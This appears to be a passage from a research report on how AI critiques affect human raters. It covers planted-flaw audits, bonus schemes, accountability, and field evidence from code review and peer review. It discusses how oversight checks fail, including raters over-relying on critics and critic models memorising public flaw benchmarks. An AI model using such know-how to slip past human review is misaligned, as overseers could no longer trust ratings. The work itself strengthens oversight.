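Airport officers have reported that they sometimes detect planted threats because the images look artificial. To measure how much this helps them, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 officers examine images from a set of 600 that the software had produced at an airport. Fake items at an odd angle to the objects around them were about 6.5 percentage points easier to detect. Only about one image in six had this problem, so the effect on overall performance was small. They estimate that without the odd angles, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

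The choice of bag mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, uncluttered bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, it would be a mistake to plant most flaws for raters in short, simple answers when the real unflagged flaws are in long, technical ones.

Planted text can also have telltale signs, such as a style that differs from the rest of the reply or a contradiction with a later sentence that the team forgot to change. Suppose the team changes the *Titanic*'s departure port from Southampton to Liverpool, but the reply still says the ship passed the Isle of Wight soon after leaving. A rater who knows the geography will notice the contradiction more easily than an ordinary error. Before using a seed, the team can ask people who don't know where it is to guess which passage was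 altered. If they guess correctly more often than chance, the seed is too obvious.

Raters can come to recognise even realistic seeds. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection rates for planted images rose over four years. Officers may have become more skilled, or they may have recognised images they had seen before, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. The data do not show which. A team that regularly adds new seeds could find out by comparing how often the same raters detect new and old ones. If detection improved only for the old seeds, that would suggest raters were remembering them.

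### Keeping seeds out of training data

An altered answer can damage the training data. If a rater misses the planted flaw and gives the answer a high score, the reward model may learn to favour answers with that kind of flaw. Planted flaws also distort comparisons, because an answer that would have won may lose only because of the added error. The safest approach is to exclude every rating of an altered answer and, if the original is needed for training, have another rater judge it. The team therefore needs a complete record of the planted flaws, stored where raters can't see it.

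Critics may also memorize the planted flaws. *FindTheFlaws* is publicly available on GitHub, so developers may include it in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident. A critic trained on a flaw and the experts' explanation of it could flag that flaw from memory while still missing similar ones in new answers. The team would then underestimate how much its critic misses. Using private flaws reduces this risk, provided the team keeps them out of the data it uses to improve the critic.

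## Does paying raters for flaws the critic missed work?

Audits can show whether raters still search for flaws the critic missed, but raters also need a reason to search. If a company pays a flat fee for each answer, a rater who accepts the critic's comments after ten minutes earns the same as one who spends another five minutes searching the rest of the answer. Raters therefore earn more per hour by accepting the critique and moving on. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but it doesn't reward finding flaws either.

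### When searching pays

Further search pays for the rater if

*p* × *B* > *T*

where *p* is the chance that the search leads to a confirmed find, *B* is the bonus for one, and *T* is what the rater's time is worth. If five minutes cost the rater £1 and the chance of a find is 10%, the bonus has to be more than £10.

The better the critic, the larger the bonus has to be. If the critic misses so few flaws that a rater has only a 2% chance of finding one in five minutes, the bonus has to exceed £50. The chance also falls as the search goes on. If it is 10% in the first five minutes and 4% in the next five, a £12 bonus makes only the first five minutes worth the rater's time. The next five would require a bonus of more than £25.

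A bonus's effect depends on how likely the rater thinks they are to find a flaw the critic missed. A rater who believes the answer is sound won't search even for a large bonus. A bonus also can't help a rater who wouldn't recognise the flaw, such as a contractor who doesn't know the Python library in question. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on crowdworkers in which performance pay raised quality only on tasks where extra effort helps.

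Holstein and colleagues also show mathematically that people can have good reason to accept AI advice when they know their own judgment is better. In their model, a person accepts the advice unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than

cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of working out the answer is worth 1 pence. The person will accept the AI's advice unless they are at least 17 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. Under flat pay, right and wrong answers earn the same, so the effort is never worth it. The remedy in the model is a bonus for correct independent answers, equal to the cost of effort divided by the person's chance of success. If the effort costs £1 and the chance of success is 10%, the bonus is again £10.

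### Four payment rules

A team could pay for unflagged flaws in several ways, each of which needs someone to confirm the find.

| Payment rule | Who confirms the find | How raters could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus per unflagged flaw | An expert or second rater | Report trivial faults, or split one flaw into several |
| Bonus weighted by severity | An expert, who also grades the flaw | Exaggerate the consequences of small faults |
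| Bonus, with a deduction for false reports | An expert, with a right of appeal | Report only flaws that are easy to prove |
| Bonus for seeded flaws only | Software, from the record of planted flaws | Learn what planted flaws look like and ignore real ones |

A fixed bonus encourages raters to report trivial flaws because those are easier to find. Suppose five minutes of a rater's time costs £1, and gives a 50% chance of finding a minor flaw if they look for those or a 10% chance of finding a serious one if they look for those instead. With a £10 bonus for either, looking for minor flaws earns £5 on average and looking for serious ones earns £1. If a minor flaw pays 50 pence and a serious one £20, the averages become 25 pence and £2, so only looking for serious flaws earns more than the time costs. But someone has to grade the flaws, and the two outside developers in Tufano and colleagues'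 study agreed only modestly on severity.

Deducting money for reports that the expert rejects discourages guessing. With a bonus *B* and a deduction *D*, reporting a suspected flaw pays on average only if the chance that the expert confirms it is above *D* ÷ (*B* + *D*). If the bonus is £10 and there is no deduction, any guess is worth reporting. A £5 deduction raises the threshold to one in three, and a £10 deduction raises it to one in two. But raters will also not report real flaws they're unsure of, which may be the ones a team most needs to know about.

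If the team pays only for flaws it planted, finds are easy to confirm because it already knows where the flaws are. But raters will rarely find one. If one answer in 20 has a planted flaw and five minutes of searching finds it half the time, the chance of a find per answer is 2.5%, so the bonus has to exceed £40 for the search to earn more than £1 on average. Raters also earn nothing for real flaws, so they may look only for the kinds of flaw the team tends to plant.

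All four rules pay only for flaws the critic missed, so raters may rush through the critic's comments. Holstein and colleagues note that people may neglect any part of a job their pay doesn't cover. A rater could even delete the critic's comment about Boston and report the wrong destination as a new find. To catch this, the person confirming a find needs to compare it with the original critique. To discourage rushing, part of the pay should depend on correct decisions about the flaws the critic flagged.

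Confirming a flaw that a rater reports can cost more than the bonus for finding it. If an expert paid £60 an hour takes ten minutes to check each report and confirms half of them, each confirmed flaw costs £20 in checking on top of a £10 bonus. Using the critic to check the reports would be cheaper, but it missed these flaws before and may fail to recognise them.

### A bonus for working without the AI

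None of the pay experiments described below paid people specifically for finding flaws that an AI critique had missed. Holstein and colleagues came closest, by paying for correct answers that people worked out themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. If they chose to classify it themselves, the AI's answer disappeared.

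One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the problem. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the problem and the AI's confidence on that photograph was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 under all three rules.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
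|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all photos | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but many then submitted the same answer as their own. Some of these matches were honest, since people who solve more problems themselves will more often agree with an AI that is right. But participants also wrote that they had chosen "solve" to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. Raters could similarly collect a bonus by rewording the critic's comments and submitting them as flaws it had missed.

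The changes in accuracy are less certain than the published p-values suggest. Holstein and colleagues report a *t* statistic of about 5 for the overall gain in the third group. With 60 people per group, their standardised difference of 0.09 would normally give a *t* of about 0.5, so their weighting method seems to have overstated the precision. By the usual calculation, even the 7-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance. The fall in outright acceptance is far too large to be explained by chance.

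The targeted bonus would also be harder to use with critiques. Holstein and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide where to offer it, but flaws the critic doesn't flag have no confidence score. A team would instead have to offer a larger bonus for the kinds of flaw its critic tends to miss.

### Paying for correct answers

Other experiments rewarded accuracy in general. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of doing a task or checking the AI's answer against what they gain by being right, and rely on the AI when the effort isn't worth it.

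To test the effect of higher pay for correct answers, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 114 people to find which of four exits led out of each of a series of large mazes, with an AI suggesting one. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

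People followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was 50 times as large, but highlighting the path, which made errors easy to check, had a larger effect. If the published estimates are in log-odds, as their size suggests, the higher bonus would reduce a 50% rate of following wrong suggestions to about 28%, and the highlighted path would reduce it to about 8%.

A team can also meet the condition for further search by lowering *T* instead of raising *B*. If good search tools let a rater do five minutes' work in two and a half, the bonus needed falls from £10 to £5. But when the critic hasn't flagged a flaw, the rater still has to find the place to check.

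The maze experiment also made the reward unusually noticeable, because everyone experienced both amounts. Each maze had one correct exit, whereas a rater doesn't know whether an unflagged flaw exists. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to high-stakes or open-ended tasks.

More recent experiments show how much people can still over-rely on AI when they are paid for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, chosen because their AI model almost always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could say "I don't know" at no cost.

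In the first of these three experiments, which had 812 participants, people who could ask the AI did so on an average of 5.4 of the six questions without payment and 4.9 with it. Payment raised their share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. People with neither AI nor payment got 28% right, so payment recovered a little over a third of the loss in accuracy. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a critique would, and payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

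These results probably overstate the net benefit of paying raters, because people almost never missed a correct answer by rejecting this AI's advice. A critic is right much more often, so the same wariness would lower *a*. The results also give some support to the concern about deductions. In one experiment, payment raised the share of "I don't know" responses among people without AI from 32% to 41%, although the increases in the other two experiments were not significant.

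Several other results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues offered fact-checking raters a bonus for accuracy, but it neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced overreliance. Recchia and colleagues offered a bonus in one part of their research. It had no significant effect, and it did not pay raters for finding flaws the critic missed. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern.

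So, at least in some tasks, pay can make people less willing to accept a wrong answer in front of them. This is evidence about *r* but not about *u*, because these participants always had a specific question to answer.

### Rewards for finding rare targets

Visual search research is closer to the rater's task of looking for something that may not be there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

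*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards made this effect smaller. That suggests a bonus could help most where unflagged flaws are rare, although under the formula the bonus would also have to be largest there. People in these tasks knew what they were looking for and had no AI reviewer to rely on. Rewarding people for finding targets can also reduce misses by making them more willing to report a target when unsure, which for raters would mean more false reports.

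Paying raters may not prevent omissions that they don't choose to make. The students in Skitka's study took part for course credit and earned nothing extra for catching an event that the automated aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed far more of these events than students without it, yet they reported as much effort. They also underestimated the aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So neither excessive trust nor a deliberate decision to save effort fully explains their errors.

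### Having to answer for one's work

A team could also ask raters to justify their judgments, which costs less than a bonus for every find. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies on accountability in people working with automation, including one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). According to Wilkins, accountability reduced omission and commission errors in both studies. These results are more promising than those of training in Skitka's earlier experiment.

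In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

Accountability may matter more when a decision aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but there was no such difference among students who were accountable for their decisions.

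A team could tell raters that a reviewer will pick some finished answers and ask how they checked the passages the critic didn't comment on. Wilkins cites a review that found accountability usually works best when people learn of it before deciding and don't know who will judge them. The team should therefore tell raters before they start, without revealing what the reviewer thinks of the critic.

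In the earlier studies, a researcher acting as an authority figure was present, which would be unusual for people who rate answers online. Wilkins told 20 of 40 participants that they would have an interview after playing a computer simulation with an automated partner, and told the rest that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently even without an authority figure present, but the task did not test whether people noticed the automation's omissions. Most accountability experiments have been short, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

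## How do these safeguards fit into working review systems?

Short experiments can't show how people behave after months of working with AI critiques. Software companies and scientific conferences already use AI critiques on real work, and some have published the results. Those results are indirect evidence about the raters that AI companies employ. Experiments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how the companies have designed tools for raters, but don't establish how their raters work now.

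### Code review

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of these, 82% had used AI to review code. Of those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

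These answers don't measure *u*. Developers can only report missed issues that somebody eventually noticed, and someone who worries about a shallow review may still have found everything. Only about 9% of invited developers took part, so the results may not represent the whole company.

To cope, over half of the developers said they had run several AI passes or AI reviewers on one change, or had seen colleagues do so, and as many had given the AI instructions specific to a team or project. The most popular strategy was for the author or an AI tool to review a change before a colleague sees it. The author can then fix the flagged flaws, and the colleague can look for the rest. Raters can't work this way, because they have to judge an answer as the model wrote it. The developers offered no helpful strategy for overreliance itself.

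Developers' habits may protect *r* better than *u*. When they came across AI comments, 89% checked whether the comments were valid, but 57% also used them to understand the change or decide where to look.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) counted human comments before and after the appliance maker Beko introduced a GPT-4 review bot. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments per change.

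| | Human comments per change, before and after | Average time to close a change, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14, 0.29 | 2 h 48 min, 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 0.37, 0.08 | 6 h 6 min, 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50, 0.49 | 20 h 22 min, 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31, 0.28 | 5 h 52 min, 8 h 20 min |

The small overall fall in human comments was not statistically significant, but comments moved in opposite directions in two of the projects. In Project 2, human comments fell by more than three quarters and code changes closed in half the time. Reviewers may have stopped looking for problems, the bot may have reported the ones they would have raised, or the later code changes may have been simpler. One developer at Beko feared that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported every problem.

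Beko could find out whether the bot caused the fall by switching it off for a random tenth of changes. It would also have to compare *u* with and without the bot to learn whether the bot had replaced reviewers' searching or discouraged it.

Larger datasets have the same limitation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI research code were leaving fewer comments per thousand changed lines, which it says may indicate reduced attention. The rate also fell for changes with no detected AI use, and larger changes could lower it even if reviewers were just as careful.

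Developers also ignore many AI comments. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. At Beko, by contrast, developers marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, but company policy required them to label every comment, and some may have chosen that label carelessly. These figures describe the developers who wrote the code, not the reviewers, so they are only a rough guide to *a*. Still, they suggest that a team should measure how people respond to its own critic before assuming that they trust it too much.

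### Highlighting the parts to review

Some tools direct reviewers to selected parts of a code change. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *From Code Review to Code Critique*. The tool, Meta's Spotlight, ranks the passages most in need of human attention. They tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. At least one of Spotlight's top five findings pointed to the right place in only about 10% of these changes, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A reviewer who read only the highlighted passages would usually have missed the known problem, although those passages may have contained others.

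Both tools ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models would probably do better. But Spotlight's omissions matter because Meta lets an author certify a change and merge it without a colleague reviewing it first if the tool highlights nothing and the code appears to match the developer's intent. In the test, Spotlight failed to mark about 42% of the flawed changes as needing a comment.

Meta later reversed 0.33% of the changes that their own authors had reviewed, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Reversals are so rare that a few cases could account for the difference, and the two kinds of change may have differed in other ways. Maddila and colleagues also report that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change, but that doesn't rule out undiscovered defects.

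### Peer review

Conferences differ in when they show reviewers an AI's text. At ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, reviewers submitted their reviews first. The AI then flagged vague or unprofessional comments and suggested improvements, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). In a randomized trial of more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and blinded evaluators found them more informative. The AI commented on the reviews, not the papers, so the trial doesn't show how an AI critique of a paper would have affected reviewers' search for flaws.

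The AAAI-26 conference gave its reviewers an AI critique of the paper itself. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received a clearly labelled AI review, without scores, in the first phase of reviewing. At least two people also reviewed each paper in that phase, and papers that advanced to the second phase received more human reviews. An independent-first rule would hide the AI review from each human reviewer until they had submitted their own.

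In a survey, 49.4% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. That doesn't rule out overreliance, because a reviewer who stopped searching early may not realise that the AI review affected their evaluation. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) made senior committee members responsible for checking the AI text for inappropriate or biased content. That check would catch bad comments but not points the AI review had missed.

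Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers and papers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser policy, and acceptance rates were also almost identical. Because both policies prohibited reviewers from asking an AI to critique the paper, these results provide little evidence about how AI critiques affect reviewers.

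An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 comes closer. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can question freely, or with an AI and more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. This could show whether AI help improves reviews overall, but measuring *u* would also require a list of known flaws in each paper. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) compares the usefulness and accuracy of AI reviews but does not measure their effect on human reviewers.

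### A combined protocol

A company could build the missing comparison into its raters' ordinary work. Suppose a team rates 1,000 answers a quarter and each takes fifty minutes. As in the earlier hypothetical example, each answer has 10 flaws, of which the critic flags 6. The protocol has four parts:

1. On 200 randomly chosen answers, raters lock their own list of flaws before the critique appears.
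2. On the other 800, raters see the critique from the start.
3. One answer in ten, among both the 200 and the 800, contains a planted flaw that the critic missed in a trial run.
4. An expert checks reported flaws that aren't in the critique, and the team pays a bonus for each confirmed one.

If raters' locked lists include 50% of the planted flaws, but raters find only 20% when they see the critique from the start, the critique is probably making them search less themselves. With 20 planted flaws among the 200 answers and 80 among the 800, a difference that large has about a 70% chance of reaching statistical significance in one quarter and over 90% in two. If the rates were 30% and 20%, the chance in one quarter would be only about one in seven.

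Two things could make the unaided rate look too low. Raters who know that a critique is coming may search less carefully, so the team could show it after only a random half of the locked lists. The team would then lose some of the critic's help on 100 answers. Raters might also secretly consult another AI. In an anonymous survey after ICML, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. If the same share of raters did so before locking their lists, and it affected them as much as the critique does, the measured difference would shrink from 30 points to about 23. The team would need about two thirds more planted flaws to detect it.

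### What each part supplies to the others

The locked lists show which real flaws the critic misses. The team can use these flaws to choose passages for a checklist, write a coverage statement, and plant more realistic flaws later. The lists also make bonuses harder to exploit, because raters can't reword critic comments they haven't seen.

The team uses the planted flaws to learn how likely a search is to succeed, which it needs to know to set the bonus. The expert's checks on reported flaws that weren't planted identify false reports and provide real flaws to plant in other answers.

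Data from real reviews can suggest which flaws to plant. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that, in 278,790 review conversations, over 95% of AI comments were about improving code or detecting defects, while people also commented on testing and on understanding the code. At Meta, security accounted for 2.0% of AI comments but 19.1% of human ones. The human sample included only comments that led to a change, so the comparison exaggerates the gap if human comments on security are especially likely to do that. The difference is still a reason to include security flaws.

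Planted flaws can also be too hard to be useful. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. If raters find almost none of the planted flaws on their own, the team can't tell whether AI critiques cause them to find even fewer. The team should therefore test the flaws first on raters who don't see a critique.

### Where the parts conflict

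A forced pause adds little once raters have locked their own list, because they have already had to think before seeing the critique. Ghosh and colleagues' results also don't support combining forcing exercises. A checklist could still help on the 800 answers where the critique appears immediately. But if the team used it only there, the comparison with the 200 answers would no longer isolate the effect of the critique. Assigning the checklist at random within both sets would avoid this problem.

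Bonuses can undermine tests that use planted flaws. If software pays raters immediately for finding planted flaws, but an expert must check real ones before raters are paid, they will soon learn which flaws were planted. The team should pay for both kinds at the same time and rate, without identifying the tests.

Improving the critic also conflicts with using planted flaws. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 25% of developers had used feedback from human reviews to improve the AI's instructions, or had seen others do so. If a team does this with every confirmed flaw, the critic will soon recognise the flaws the team meant to plant. The team should therefore hold some confirmed flaws back and recheck its whole stock of flaws whenever the critic changes.

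Rating one set of answers can also affect how raters handle the other. A rater who regularly searches alone may get better at searching on the other answers too, much as the raters in Jain and colleagues' study seemed to improve with practice. That would improve the ratings, but it would make the critique look less harmful than it is for raters who always have one. Including a few raters who always see the critique from the start would help check for this effect.

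### Where the time goes

The table estimates the extra work. It assumes that a locked list adds 15% to a review, the higher estimate from Everett and colleagues' study. It also assumes that the critic catches 60% of the flaws the team tries to plant, so the team has to prepare 250 to get 100 that the critic misses. The other assumptions are that half of the reports the expert checks are correct, and the ten-minute figures.

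| Task | Calculation | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 1,000 × 50 minutes | 833 |
| Locked lists | 200 × 7.5 minutes | 25 |
| Preparing flaws to plant | 250 × 10 minutes | 42 |
| Rating the unaltered originals | 100 × 50 minutes | 83 |
| Checking reported flaws | 2,080 × 10 minutes | 347 |

The protocol adds about 497 hours, or 60%, and checking reports takes most of that. The team could instead check a random quarter of the reports and pay four times the bonus for those it confirms. A rater's expected pay per real find would stay the same, although some raters might find the uncertain pay less attractive. Checking would then take about 87 hours, and the whole protocol would add 237 hours, or 28%.

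Those 237 hours would also be enough for a second review of 284 answers. If the second raters worked without the critique and found half of the flaws the first raters missed, they would find about 540 more flaws. The real number would probably be lower, because raters tend to miss the same hard flaws. With the locked lists, raters would find about 240 more flaws if the lists restored *u* to 0.5 on the 200 answers and *a* stayed the same. To match the second reviews, the planted flaws and bonuses would also have to raise *u* by about 0.1 on the other 800 answers. The protocol would measure whether they did if it ran alongside a group of raters who had critiques but no planted flaws or bonuses.
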